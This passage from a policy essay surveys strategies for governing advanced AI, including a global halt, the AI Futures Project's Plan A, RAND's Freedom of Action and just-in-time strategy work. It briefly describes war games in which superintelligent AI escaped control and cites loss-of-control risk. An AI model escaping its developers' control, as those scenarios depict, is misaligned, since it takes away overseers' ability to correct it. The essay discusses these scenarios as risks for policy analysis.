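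The scenario they favour has two stages. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development on demand. To do this, they would reach some common understanding of the risks, monitor the specialised chips that frontier models need, and prepare emergency plans. Later they would use the Off Switch to impose a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium lasting until researchers had good reason to think progress could resume safely, which might take decades.

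Separating the two stages is the most persuasive part of the proposal. A government that doubts the extinction argument could still want an off switch, because it would also help against terrorism or in a sudden crisis, and building it doesn't commit anyone to using it. But much of the design is missing. Barnett and Scher list about 400 open research questions across their four scenarios, including how much computing power governments would need to monitor during a halt. They also admit that a halt would be difficult to achieve, would delay AI's benefits, and isn't a complete strategy.

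The most serious objection is that a halt might end before anyone has solved the alignment problem. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander notes that the START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving during a halt, so a dangerous system would need less and less hardware. A country that had hidden some chips could then make progress while everyone else stood still. Supporters of a halt can reply that this is too pessimistic about what frightened governments would do, and that a moratorium is meant to provide the understanding needed to end it safely. Neither side has much evidence, since governments have never tried to stop a technology this valuable by treaty.

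### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, tries to get around this objection by letting AI development continue slowly while a treaty is in force. Its *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, came out in July 2026 and tells a detailed story that runs to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". *AI 2040* recommends the deal at its centre without forecasting it, but does predict the effects that follow. According to Alexander, who wrote some of the text, the United States makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave as they realistically would, including by cheating.

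*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a scenario in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, all new training runs stop, and after long negotiations training resumes under joint rules. Other countries with large AI programmes or a part in making chips join the agreement. Each country regulates its own companies, and the others can see what those companies are doing.

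Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, explained its four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The first and most important is to buy time by banning intelligence explosions. The second is "total research transparency", which means companies publish their training methods and the activity in their research data centres, but not the models themselves or their customers' conversations. The third is that companies in many countries can then catch up, so that no single firm or government controls all the most powerful AI. The fourth is that governments must be able to reverse the growth in computing power if the deal collapses.

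Development then pauses in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the best human experts. Economic output still roughly doubles every year. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the government supports people with a "citizens' dividend". Vast numbers of expert-level AIs work on alignment, and the pause can continue indefinitely if they don't succeed. They do succeed in the scenario, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

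Plan A depends on governments finding nearly all the important chips, which it estimates at 98.5% of those already in existence, and on whoever controls the rest being unable to get far with them. Kokotajlo argues that if a hidden project with about 1% of the world's computing power could reach superintelligence in two years, today's leading companies could presumably do it in months, so the present situation would be even more dangerous than he thinks. If progress instead depends heavily on computing power, hidden projects are slow and a treaty is easier to enforce. This is a good reply to people who think hidden projects make any deal pointless, but it doesn't show that a deal would work, because a hidden project could also copy the research that the treaty makes public.

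The difference between Plan A and a halt is smaller than it seems. The authors say people should prefer a halt if they expect the agreement to be stable and think more capable AI would add little to safety research. They also think the best halt would stop progress for several years while the world worked out a plan, and then let it resume.

### If the deal collapses

Under Plan A, the world keeps building data centres during the slowdown. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compares this to halting a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with flammable wood. He uses figures from the plan's supplements, in which total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would therefore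 take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day in 2040 (625 times as fast).

The second figure is probably too extreme. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some research steps take a fixed amount of time no matter how many chips are available. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, nobody can learn from it on the first day. But even an explosion that took a month would leave governments little time to respond.

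Under a proposal called "mutually assured compute destruction", new chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. The United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada, so that each country could seize the other's data centres without attacking the other's homeland. The owner would presumably destroy its chips first to prevent their capture. If the deal broke down, both countries would return to roughly the computing power they had before it.

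Davidson doubts that a government could detect cheating and destroy the data centres within days, but he worries more that it would choose not to. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here deter a country from punishing a cheat, because it would lose its own data centres in return. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which could quickly replace what was lost and would by then make up most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate. On the plan's figures, the destruction would reduce its computing power in 2040 from a bit more than half that of the United States to a tenth, because the older chips that survive are mostly American.

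Kokotajlo replies that the drawback is deliberate. He says governments should destroy data centres only to stop something even worse, and should settle lesser disputes through tariffs, threats and ordinary diplomacy. He accepts that the United States might one day go ahead, betting that no other government would carry out its threats. He thinks this would still be better than the present race, because the world would have had several more years to prepare and other governments would presumably have judged the danger tolerable. His argument is reasonable if those governments judge correctly, but his greatest concern is that regulators will make bad decisions.

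How much the objection matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without the deal. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the deal holds, and one person thinks it is 60% without a deal and 90% if a deal is made and then collapses. For her, Plan A reduces the risk as long as the chance of collapse is below about 65%. Suppose someone else puts the risk at 10% without a deal and 50% after a collapse. He should support Plan A only if the chance of collapse is below about 11%. People who are less worried about AI therefore need much more confidence in the treaty to support it.

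Davidson would at first do the opposite of Plan A, freezing the construction of chips and data centres and letting capabilities grow slowly through better software. If this turned out to be less safe, governments could allow more chips later, whereas persuading them to destroy a huge stock of chips would be much harder. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative. His main reservations are that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, that new designs may break existing safety methods, and that spare computing power would let developers use safer but less efficient systems. Neither is confident about which version is safer, but Davidson's is easier to reverse, which matters a lot when so much is unknown.

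### Would the two governments agree?

The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He thinks China would sign mainly because it was losing. It would gain access to American algorithms, and in return the United States would lock in some of its advantage in computing power. But he says Chinese leaders currently probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but isn't the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. A government that doesn't think it is losing a race for AGI has less reason to make concessions for a truce.

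The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the related point that China already leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. A defender of the plan replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. This is true, but it means the two countries may never want a deal at the same time.

The critique's main complaint is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. Countries might well refuse to put their economies at a rival's mercy without clearer rules. The reply was that improvising would still be better than the status quo, and that the authors would welcome a better design. The critique also warns that governments could read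 nearly everything that people and businesses do with AI, because the plan guarantees the deletion of users' data for only a tiny share of computing. The reply offered to make that share much larger.

The AI Futures Project has tested some of these ideas in about 100 war games. The countries in them often agreed to a drastic shutdown, but usually too late, after a superintelligent AI had escaped control. About ten games began with an informal agreement to try something like Plan A, and these went much better on average, though some still failed. In roughly two games, the players limited computing power without making research public, learned little about alignment, and then lost control when a new administration removed the limits. The games are of little use for estimating how likely success is, since the person playing the AIs decides whether they are aligned. They are more useful for finding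 ways a plan could fail.

Within weeks of publishing Plan A, Kokotajlo said he would probably change the order of its steps. In the new order, the United States would first regulate its own companies, for example by requiring them to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training. It would seek a deal if China then raced ahead. He argues that this would slow China too, because much of its progress comes from copying American methods. If he is right, the United States would lose less by moving first than the prisoner's dilemma implies.

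## Strategies that keep several courses open

Deterrence by sabotage, a worldwide halt and Plan A would each work well in some circumstances and badly in others, and nobody yet knows which circumstances the world will face. Several researchers at RAND conclude that the United States should spend money now to keep several courses open, and choose among them when it knows more.

Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's research on global and emerging risks, gave a simple version of the argument in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025). A crash programme like the Manhattan Project makes sense if the only aim is to keep an American lead, but it might provoke China into racing. A moratorium until researchers know how to control AI would reduce the risk of a rogue system, but another country might pull ahead and turn the technology into a weapon.

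In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) point out that events have often overturned American plans. George W. Bush meant to reduce the country's commitments abroad until the attacks of September 2001. Barack Obama was trying to withdraw from the Middle East when revolutions broke out across the Arab world, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hopes of a stable relationship with Moscow.

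### Freedom of Action

The most developed strategy of this kind is "Freedom of Action", from RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage* (2026), which came out in September. It has two aims, to secure American advantage and to ensure that humanity survives with "agency", meaning that people still direct their own future. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, describes its four lines of effort:

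- **Coexistence.** The government funds safety research and tools that preserve human agency, spreads the benefits of AI, and prepares society for disruption.
- **Security.** It learns how advanced AI is at home and abroad, including who has how much computing power. It also develops technology for verifying agreements and trains regulators.
- **Existing institutions.** It overhauls the national security agencies so that they can use AI and cope with its effects.
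- **Capacity to respond.** It gives decision-makers better information, teaches the public about AI, and writes emergency plans for crises.

The first two strategies develop an idea from *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that people can coexist with advanced AI only if they build institutions that keep humans in charge, and that they can build those institutions only if rival powers are stable enough to give each other time.

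RAND compares seven archetypal strategies in three families.

| Family | Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other countries' programmes |
| Coexistence | Co-Development | Build safe superintelligence in a consortium that includes China, with pooled computing power and joint monitoring |
| Coexistence | Preparedness | Coordinate informally, through voluntary commitments, phased releases and incident reports, and learn to recover from accidents |
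| Denial | Moratorium | Seek a verifiable worldwide halt above agreed thresholds |
| Denial | Deterrence | Halt its own frontier development and prevent everyone else's, by destruction if necessary |
| Denial | Continuity of Society | Build isolated, self-sustaining settlements in case everything else fails |
| Acceleration | Acceleration | Rely on markets and rapid improvement to make AI safe in the course of making it useful |

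Deterrence here is stricter than the version Hendrycks and colleagues propose, under which the United States would stay competitive in AI.

Which strategy is best depends on five uncertainties. The most basic is how soon AI's risks will outweigh its benefits. If that point is near, the government should buy time and build defences. If it is far off, or if people would be in more danger without advanced AI, there is a better case for going faster. Another is whether people and advanced AI can coexist stably at all. If they can't, all three coexistence strategies will fail however well a government carries them out.

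The remaining three are about power: whether countries can agree to hold back, whether one country can gain a lead large enough to dictate terms to the rest, and whether governments can suppress an AI programme, at home or abroad, by controlling the technology.

Suppose danger is near and coexistence is impossible. If countries can agree to hold back, the United States should seek a moratorium. If they can't, but the United States can suppress foreign programmes, it could turn to deterrence. If neither is possible, only the settlements are left. Because the same belief about how dangerous AI is can lead to three quite different strategies, agreement about the danger would not be enough to choose one.

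Some evidence about decisive leads already makes dominance look less promising. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) expects discoveries made with AI to spread rapidly to America's rivals, leaving Washington little time to turn them into lasting advantages. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* puts the American lead over China in frontier models at two or three months, down from an assumed lead of more than a year, and argues that no single threshold gives lasting advantage. But this evidence concerns AI that improves at roughly today's pace, and a three-month lead could matter far more during an intelligence explosion.

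### What it is worth to wait

Keeping options open can be better than choosing now, as an invented example shows. A government doesn't know whether danger is near or far. It can choose restraint or acceleration now, or it can give up 10 points to prepare for both, find out whether the danger is near, and then choose the policy that suits.

| | Danger near | Danger far | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
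| **Restraint** | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| **Acceleration** | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| **Keep options open** | 70 | 90 | 80 |

The third row takes the better payoff in each column and subtracts the cost, which gives 80 − 10 = 70 if danger is near and 100 − 10 = 90 if it is far. Its average of 80 is well above the other two. A government with free and perfect information would average 90, while the best choice it could make without that information averages 60, so the information is worth 30 points.

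All this assumes that the warning comes in time. Suppose it may not, and that companies keep accelerating unless someone stops them. If danger is near and the government misses it, the country gets acceleration's payoff of 0 and has also paid for preparations it never used, for a total of −10. Let t be the chance of a timely warning if danger is near. The near-danger payoff is then 70t − 10(1 − t), or 80t − 10, and the average across both worlds is

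½(80t − 10) + ½(90) = 40t + 40.

This exceeds the 60 for restraint only if t is more than one half. If t is lower, the government would do better to choose restraint now, even though it might prove unnecessary.

The answer also depends on how likely near danger was to begin with. If that chance is 70% instead of 50%, the chance of timely warning, t, has to be above about 86%. If the chance of near danger is more than five in six, restraint is better even with perfect warning, because the government gives something up to keep open an option it will rarely use. False alarms also raise the required t. At even odds, if there is a 20% chance that the government wrongly holds back when danger is far, t has to be above 65% instead of 50%. A government that wants to keep its options open therefore needs better forecasts than one that has already committed itself.

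A government that recognises a danger also needs the authority to act on it. If there is a 70% chance that officials recognise the danger in time, and a 70% chance that they can then stop dangerous development in time, the chance of both is 49%, which is too low. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the position of Sam Altman at OpenAI and Dario Amodei at Anthropic, who make the major decisions about releasing their companies' models. Officials who have the authority may still be slow to use it, as players were in the crisis games described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*.

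Acceleration is a realistic default. Clark thinks it describes most of current American policy, and a RAND model of the race suggests that incentives will keep favouring faster development until countries can coordinate on the basis of a shared understanding of the risks. But governments can change the default, for example by requiring companies to hold back until a regulator is satisfied that danger is far off. If the regulator never reached a view, the country would get restraint's payoffs less the cost of preparing, or 70 and 30, so the worst outcome would be 30 instead of −10. However, a government that imposed this rule would already have gone some way towards choosing restraint.

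### Options that expire

Some options disappear if nobody prepares for them. One is an agreement between rival states to hold back, which Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon studied in RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026). In the first stage of their model, each state decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. In the second, the states interact repeatedly until AGI arrives, and each can comply with the agreement, race openly or cheat in secret.

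They found that a state which can't see what its own companies are doing can't prove to a rival that it is complying. Both states might prefer mutual restraint but fail to achieve it because each doubts that the other will open its industry to inspection. As in Root's model, fear of a shared catastrophe helps somewhat. But it doesn't deter a state that cheats just to reach AGI first, so the other side has to be able to detect cheating.

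Detecting cheating becomes less useful as AGI approaches, because less time is left to punish it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a state gains 5 points by cheating and, if caught, loses 2 points a year until AGI arrives. If monitors catch every cheat, the threat of punishment works only while AGI is more than two and a half years away, or more than five years if they catch half. Once AGI is closer than that, only penalties that apply after it exists still deter cheating, such as a smaller share of its benefits.

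Sytsma and Moon therefore recommend licences, facility audits, incident reports and registries of computing power, which they regard as part of national security as well as regulation. They also recommend developing ways to check compliance without exposing secrets, and considering whether to help a rival pay for its own oversight, because the agreement can't work unless the more reluctant side accepts inspection. If a government delays all this until it is sure it wants an agreement, it may be too late to get one.

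### Is this a way of not deciding?

CSIS describes grand strategy as making difficult choices and trade-offs and setting priorities. By that standard, a strategy that considers seven possibilities can look like an excuse to do none of these.

It is partly unfair to call this approach waiting, because a government that followed it would have a lot to do. Inspectors, registries and emergency plans require money and political effort, and the companies they affect may well resist them. Clark thinks the main lesson of Freedom of Action is that the United States must spend a lot, and he compares its present policy to buying a faster engine for a car but no seatbelts, headlights or brakes. Mazarr and Agachi's earlier survey of national strategies also ends with several "no-regret" steps that could serve as the foundations of a comprehensive strategy.

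The complaint is stronger where options exclude one another. If the United States pooled its computing power with China, it would give up the lead that dominance requires. If it built data centres as fast as possible to stay ahead, the larger stock of chips would make a later moratorium harder to enforce. Tom Davidson has the same concern about the growing stock of chips under Plan A. Every budget favours some of the seven strategies over others, even if unintentionally.

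People who do have a preferred strategy face the same problem with their backup plans. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, wants campaigners to work for a global pause lasting decades but to prepare for failure. In the fallback, the AI companies that take alignment seriously would pause together shortly before superintelligence and work on alignment, with help from the most advanced AIs, for as long as their joint lead over everyone else allowed. He calls this dangerous but can't think of a better plan if the world fails to agree on a pause. He therefore opposes asking careful companies to stop on their own now, because he thinks it would give up the fallback and add little or nothing to the chance of a pause. But the fallback requires those companies to be as far ahead as possible, and trying to get there could speed up the race that the pause is meant to end.

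The best way to tell a real hedge from a postponed decision is to ask officials, before a crisis, what evidence would make the government change course and who would give the order. If they can't answer both questions, they are in practice following the acceleration strategy with some extra precautions.

### Riding out the transition

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) aims more narrowly to avoid disaster on the way to AGI. It proposes funding a more resilient AI industry and defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. It would not make winning the race the goal or try to slow the race.

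RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026) argues that governments probably have little control over the pace of the AI transition. It compares the transition to taking a boat down unmapped rapids, where the crew's main job is to stay upright. Its model is the change in the nuclear rivalry between the 1950s and the late 1960s. Once both superpowers had weapons that could survive a first strike, their leaders could take more time to decide in a crisis, and a misunderstanding was less likely to be fatal.

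The nuclear superpowers took more than a decade to reach that position. An essay featured in RAND's *Research and Commentary* argues that AGI won't allow so much time to adapt, so countries may have to build in advance the freedom of action they took for granted in the nuclear era. Rideout is also mainly a plan for avoiding war, and it would do much less about an AI system that escaped its developers' control.

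Resilience can also be the goal of policy as a whole. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) proposes this because experts disagree about almost everything else, including how fast AI will advance and whether fast progress is desirable. Resilience means the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, in the economy and in communities as well as in national security. The paper criticises both governments' "do-nothing" approach to social media and their present "wait-and-see" approach to AI. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues to people who care more about competition that resilience and risk management should be core elements of a competitive national strategy.

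In the decision table, resilience would reduce the harm from a missed warning. If it raised the payoff in that case from −10 to 20, keeping options open would beat restraint whenever the chance of a timely warning exceeded one in five, rather than one in two. This large improvement applies only to disasters from which a society can recover, which excludes extinction and possibly a permanent loss of control.

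The restraint that CSIS recommends applies to American military power, not to AI development as in the table. Besides making the domestic investments described earlier, the United States would buy more drones, employ fewer soldiers, forgo many overseas military commitments and perhaps cut its defence budget. It would also rely less on trade restrictions to hold back China, partly because China controls 98% of the world's gallium supply and processes 90% of its rare earth minerals, so it can retaliate.

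This strategy's approach to AI is close to acceleration. It rests on a fairly confident judgement that Chinese AI is not an existential threat, and it provides little protection if the danger comes from the technology rather than from China. It keeps money and troops free for other purposes, but leaves fewer ways to slow AI down.

### Whose options?

A third kind of restraint concerns how a country would use powerful AI once it had it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the risk that other countries take extreme preventive action because they think, rightly or wrongly, that American AI threatens their survival. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could make itself safer by showing those countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

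This is a problem for a strategy of keeping every option open, because dominance is one of the options. Chinese officials who see the United States preserving the ability to suppress their AI programme can't easily tell whether it plans to use that ability or is only keeping it as a precaution. To reassure them, the United States might have to make dominance visibly harder for itself, for example by letting inspectors into its data centres. Keeping the option of a moratorium or joint development could then require giving up the option of dominance.

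The two countries share some interests. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese version of the paper by Predd and colleagues for a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, was most struck by its claim that both want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". This shared interest could support an agreement against building AI that nobody can control. It helps less with Freedom of Action's other aim of securing American advantage, which China has strong reason to resist.

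Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, examines the moral side of this conflict using the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons. Agent-neutral reasons apply to everyone. Suffering is bad whoever is suffering, for instance, so anyone has a reason to reduce it. Agent-relative reasons come from a person's own role or commitments, such as a US president's special duties to American citizens. Nagel thought both kinds were legitimate and that no amount of reasoning would remove the tension between them.

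Cibralic argues that leaders should first rule out strategies that carry catastrophic and irreversible risks to people anywhere, rather than simply weigh those risks against benefits to their own citizens. They should favour their own citizens only when choosing among the strategies that remain. Suppose one strategy would bring the United States great wealth with a 5% risk of global catastrophe, and another would bring less wealth with a 1% risk. Leaders who simply weighed costs and benefits could justify the first strategy if the American gain were large enough, but leaders who treated any risk above 2% as impermissible would have to reject it regardless of the gain.

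Choosing the limit is hard. Every strategy may carry some risk of catastrophe, even a moratorium, since it could collapse, so a limit of zero could rule out all of them. A government would also need to estimate the risks well enough to know which strategies fall within the limit, and estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary far more widely than from 1% to 5%.

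## The case for narrower or later strategy work

Leaders who want to keep the risk of catastrophe below some limit need estimates good enough to tell 1% from 5%, and nobody has them. One response is to do more research on the whole problem now. Another is to leave most of it until AI systems can do the research, and focus now on the few questions that can't wait. Some critics have doubts beyond timing, because they think organisations will affect the pace of change more than AI capabilities will, or that grand strategies rarely guide what governments do.

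### Just-in-time strategy

Supporters of "just-in-time" strategy argue that there are far more open questions about AI than people to work on them, but that AI will at some point greatly multiply research capacity. Their rough guess is that capacity will reach 100 times today's level in about five years, with a range from 18 months to 15 years.

If research capacity increases 100-fold in five years, five years of today's work would then take about 18 days (1,826 ÷ 100). So researchers who spend the next five years on a question that nobody has to answer until year ten would save their successors only about 18 days. The saving would still be small if the date were different, at about 5 days if the increase came in 18 months and about 55 days if it took 15 years. Research today therefore has to be useful before the increase, or else bring it forward or improve it.

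Research on a question now is worth roughly the value of having a good answer in time for the decision, multiplied by the chance that the decision comes due before the extra capacity arrives. If the decision comes later, research now saves only a few days. Suppose the chance is 80% for a question about limits on executive power and 5% for one about how to divide up distant galaxies. The galaxies question would have to be 16 times as valuable to answer to deserve as much effort. Some people think the long-run stakes are thousands of times larger. They would still choose the galaxies question unless its chance of coming due early were much lower than 5% or present-day research on it were nearly useless, and just-in-time strategists tend to believe both.

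They would therefore postpone any question about the later stages of AI unless someone can show that it is urgent. This covers most work on legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents, on the exact terms of bargains with misaligned AIs, and on who should own what in space. They would keep working on what AI will transform first, whether coups or power-seeking AI are a serious danger before superintelligence, which checks and balances will fail as AI does more of society's work, and what to automate early. They make exceptions for a quick first look at a distant question, as a hedge against being wrong about what can wait, for basic concepts, which AI may be slow to improve, and for problems that may need years of thought that can't be done in parallel.

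Plan A works backward from a good outcome in 2040, through several periods, each very different from the last. Just-in-time strategists doubt anyone can reason reliably that far ahead, and would aim only to leave the world in a good position when AI takes over most of the research. They assume progress will be fairly continuous, with small transformations before large ones. If superintelligence arrived before AI was much help with strategy, there might be no chance to do the postponed work.

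### Decisions that come before the help

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue against leaving too much to future AI. They reject the view that everything depends on whether alignment fails and humanity permanently loses power, or succeeds and AI solves the remaining problems. They expect that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a few years. This would raise a rapid series of "grand challenges", developments that force important and hard-to-reverse decisions. Besides AI takeover, these include new weapons of mass destruction, seizure of power by whoever controls superintelligence, races to grab resources in space, and digital beings whose interests matter morally.

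If a century of technological progress took five years, each year would bring twenty years' worth. A treaty that took three years to negotiate would take effect after sixty years' worth of progress.

Some of these challenges may arise before there is an aligned superintelligence to help with them. For example, automated research could produce a new biological weapon early on. Others come later, but the opportunity to deal with them closes early. Two rival countries might agree to share the resources of space while each fears losing the race for those resources, but a country that is clearly ahead has much less reason to share. People can also change when decision-makers get superintelligent advice and how they use it, which matters because a president who has such an adviser may not consult it.

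MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly agree with the just-in-time strategists about early dangers. They differ more over subjects such as space and digital minds, which MacAskill and Moorhouse count among the grand challenges and the just-in-time strategists would mostly postpone. Who is right depends on whether the opportunities in these areas close before the extra research capacity arrives. Just-in-time strategists already think such questions about timing are worth studying now.

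A more general weakness of the 18-day figure is that it applies only to work that AI can do. Let f be the share that people still have to do at today's speed, such as checking the results, persuading officials or negotiating. Five years of work would then take

5 × (f + (1 − f)/100) years.

If f is zero, this is 18 days. If f is one tenth, it is about 200 days, and if f is one half, it is just over two and a half years. So a human share of one tenth makes present work about eleven times as valuable as the simple calculation implies, though waiting would still usually be better. If the share is one half, the case for waiting is weak.

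### Can AI judge a strategy?

The size of f depends heavily on whether AI can both produce and judge strategic work. If it can't judge it, people will have to read a hundred times as many proposals and decide which are any good. Nobody has tested AI on exactly this, but some tests come close.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can recognise good proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who was strongly confident after discussion had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and the model has to pick the higher-scored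 one.

Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. Guessing would give 50%, and other researchers would get an estimated 77%. The other models, including the newer Claude Opus 5, all scored close enough to 50% that chance could explain their results.

Some of the failures look fixable. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, models changed their stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, although this test covered only 18 pairs.

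The human figure also needs careful interpretation, because researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion. Their agreement was clearly better than chance only when they had talked and were strongly confident, whereas the models had no such discussion. When researchers disagreed, the most common identifiable reason (23% of cases) was different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. Disagreements about AI strategy involve many such differences. AI might therefore not have to be very good to match human strategists, but people would find it hard to tell when it had.

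Models do better at judging arguments. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of reasoning on questions that experiments and proofs can't settle. The main test, with 60% of the weight, compares models' ratings of arguments with experts' ratings. It uses short texts that defend a position on a subject such as AI safety, ethics or politics, along with critiques of those texts. Experts rate the critiques for strength, correctness, clarity and other qualities (*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, 2026). The other two tests, with 20% each, measure whether a model's beliefs are consistent with each other and how well it reasons about decisions that involve predictions or near-copies of itself.

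Because experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would score only about 85 out of 100 on the main test. The highest realistic score on the index is therefore 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91. Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 73.6, in August 2026, and scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. But Opus 5 was one of the models that did no better than chance on the research proposals. Recognizing a bad argument seems easier than judging which project is worth several months of work.

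AI is better still when it can try things out. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power for its experiments as the best human experts to reach the same scores on eight AI research tasks. In those tasks, the model ran an experiment, saw the result and chose the next one. A strategist can't run the arrival of AGI several times to see which plan works best. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes similar unevenness in GPT-6.2 Astra, saying that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one person's impression, but it fits the test results.

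If this pattern lasts, AI will speed up work with quick feedback, including much of the work that makes AI more capable, before it is much use for strategy. People would then have to make more of the dangerous decisions before AI could help, and fewer questions could wait. Starting with the most urgent questions would still make sense, but there would be more of them than the 18-day calculation suggests. The case for working directly on AI's judgement, which just-in-time strategists already consider a good use of the time, would also be stronger.

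### If organisations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, object to what AI strategists usually study. They sort opinions by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a capable model and its effects on the world. Many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence to overcome these obstacles. Some of the industry's strongest critics expect the same, so they mostly try to slow down capabilities. People who want to protect existing professions and rules understand the obstacles well, but treat today's institutions as fixed. The "missing quadrant" consists of the few people who take both AI's power and the obstacles seriously.

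Narayanan and Kapoor presented an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" didn't mean unimportant. They rejected the habit of treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

Their example in the later essay is medicine. AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years. If a drug took three years to discover and seven to test (these figures are invented), making discovery ten times as fast would cut the total from 10 years to 7.3. If regulators also found a safe way to halve the length of trials, the total would fall to 3.8. Most of the time saved would then come from reforming the trials, which depends on regulators, hospitals and the law. Kapoor and colleagues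 complain that enthusiasts ignore the need for such reform, and that defenders of existing institutions tend to point out the obstacle and stop there.

Software provides some evidence, and it should be a favourable case for AI because programmers adopted the tools early and code is easy to distribute. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match either. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works, and find people who want it. The gap may narrow as companies reorganise around the tools, as factories eventually did around electric motors, but Kapoor and colleagues expect that reorganisation to be slow.

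A strategist who accepts this view would spend less time on the moment when someone first builds AGI and more on particular institutions. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) applies similar reasoning to competition with China. It argues that American national security circles are preparing for a sprint to AGI that somebody will win within a few years, when they face a marathon over diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy and society. A three-month lead, which could decide a sprint, could matter less in a marathon than whether small firms, schools and government offices learn to use what the leading laboratories have already built. This is still a national strategy, but many of its measures would be worth taking whoever built the best model.

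Some dangers, however, don't depend on diffusion. A terrorist could use AI to design a pathogen, or an AI system could escape its developer's control, before hospitals have reorganised to use AI. AI companies may also remove their own obstacles much faster than the rest of the economy does, so AI research could speed up enormously while clinical trials take as long as ever. Kapoor and colleagues consider this possibility worth studying, though they don't think AI can yet do open-ended research. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

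Slow institutions are also slow to defend themselves. If testing a drug takes seven years, testing a vaccine against an engineered disease may take nearly as long. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence. RAND starts from a very different position but proposes something similar, a grand strategy of resilience.

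*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may well be right, but it isn't evidence against the essay. A better test is whether the gap between what AI can do and what organisations get out of it is closing. Judging by the software figures, that gap seems to have still been wide in 2026.

If institutions take years to change, work on them is among the hardest to postpone. AI could draft a better system of drug trials in an afternoon, but regulators, doctors and companies would need years to agree to it and carry it out, so f in the formula above would be large. People who find both objections persuasive should put off the remote questions and start on institutional reform now.

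### Doubts from the study of statecraft

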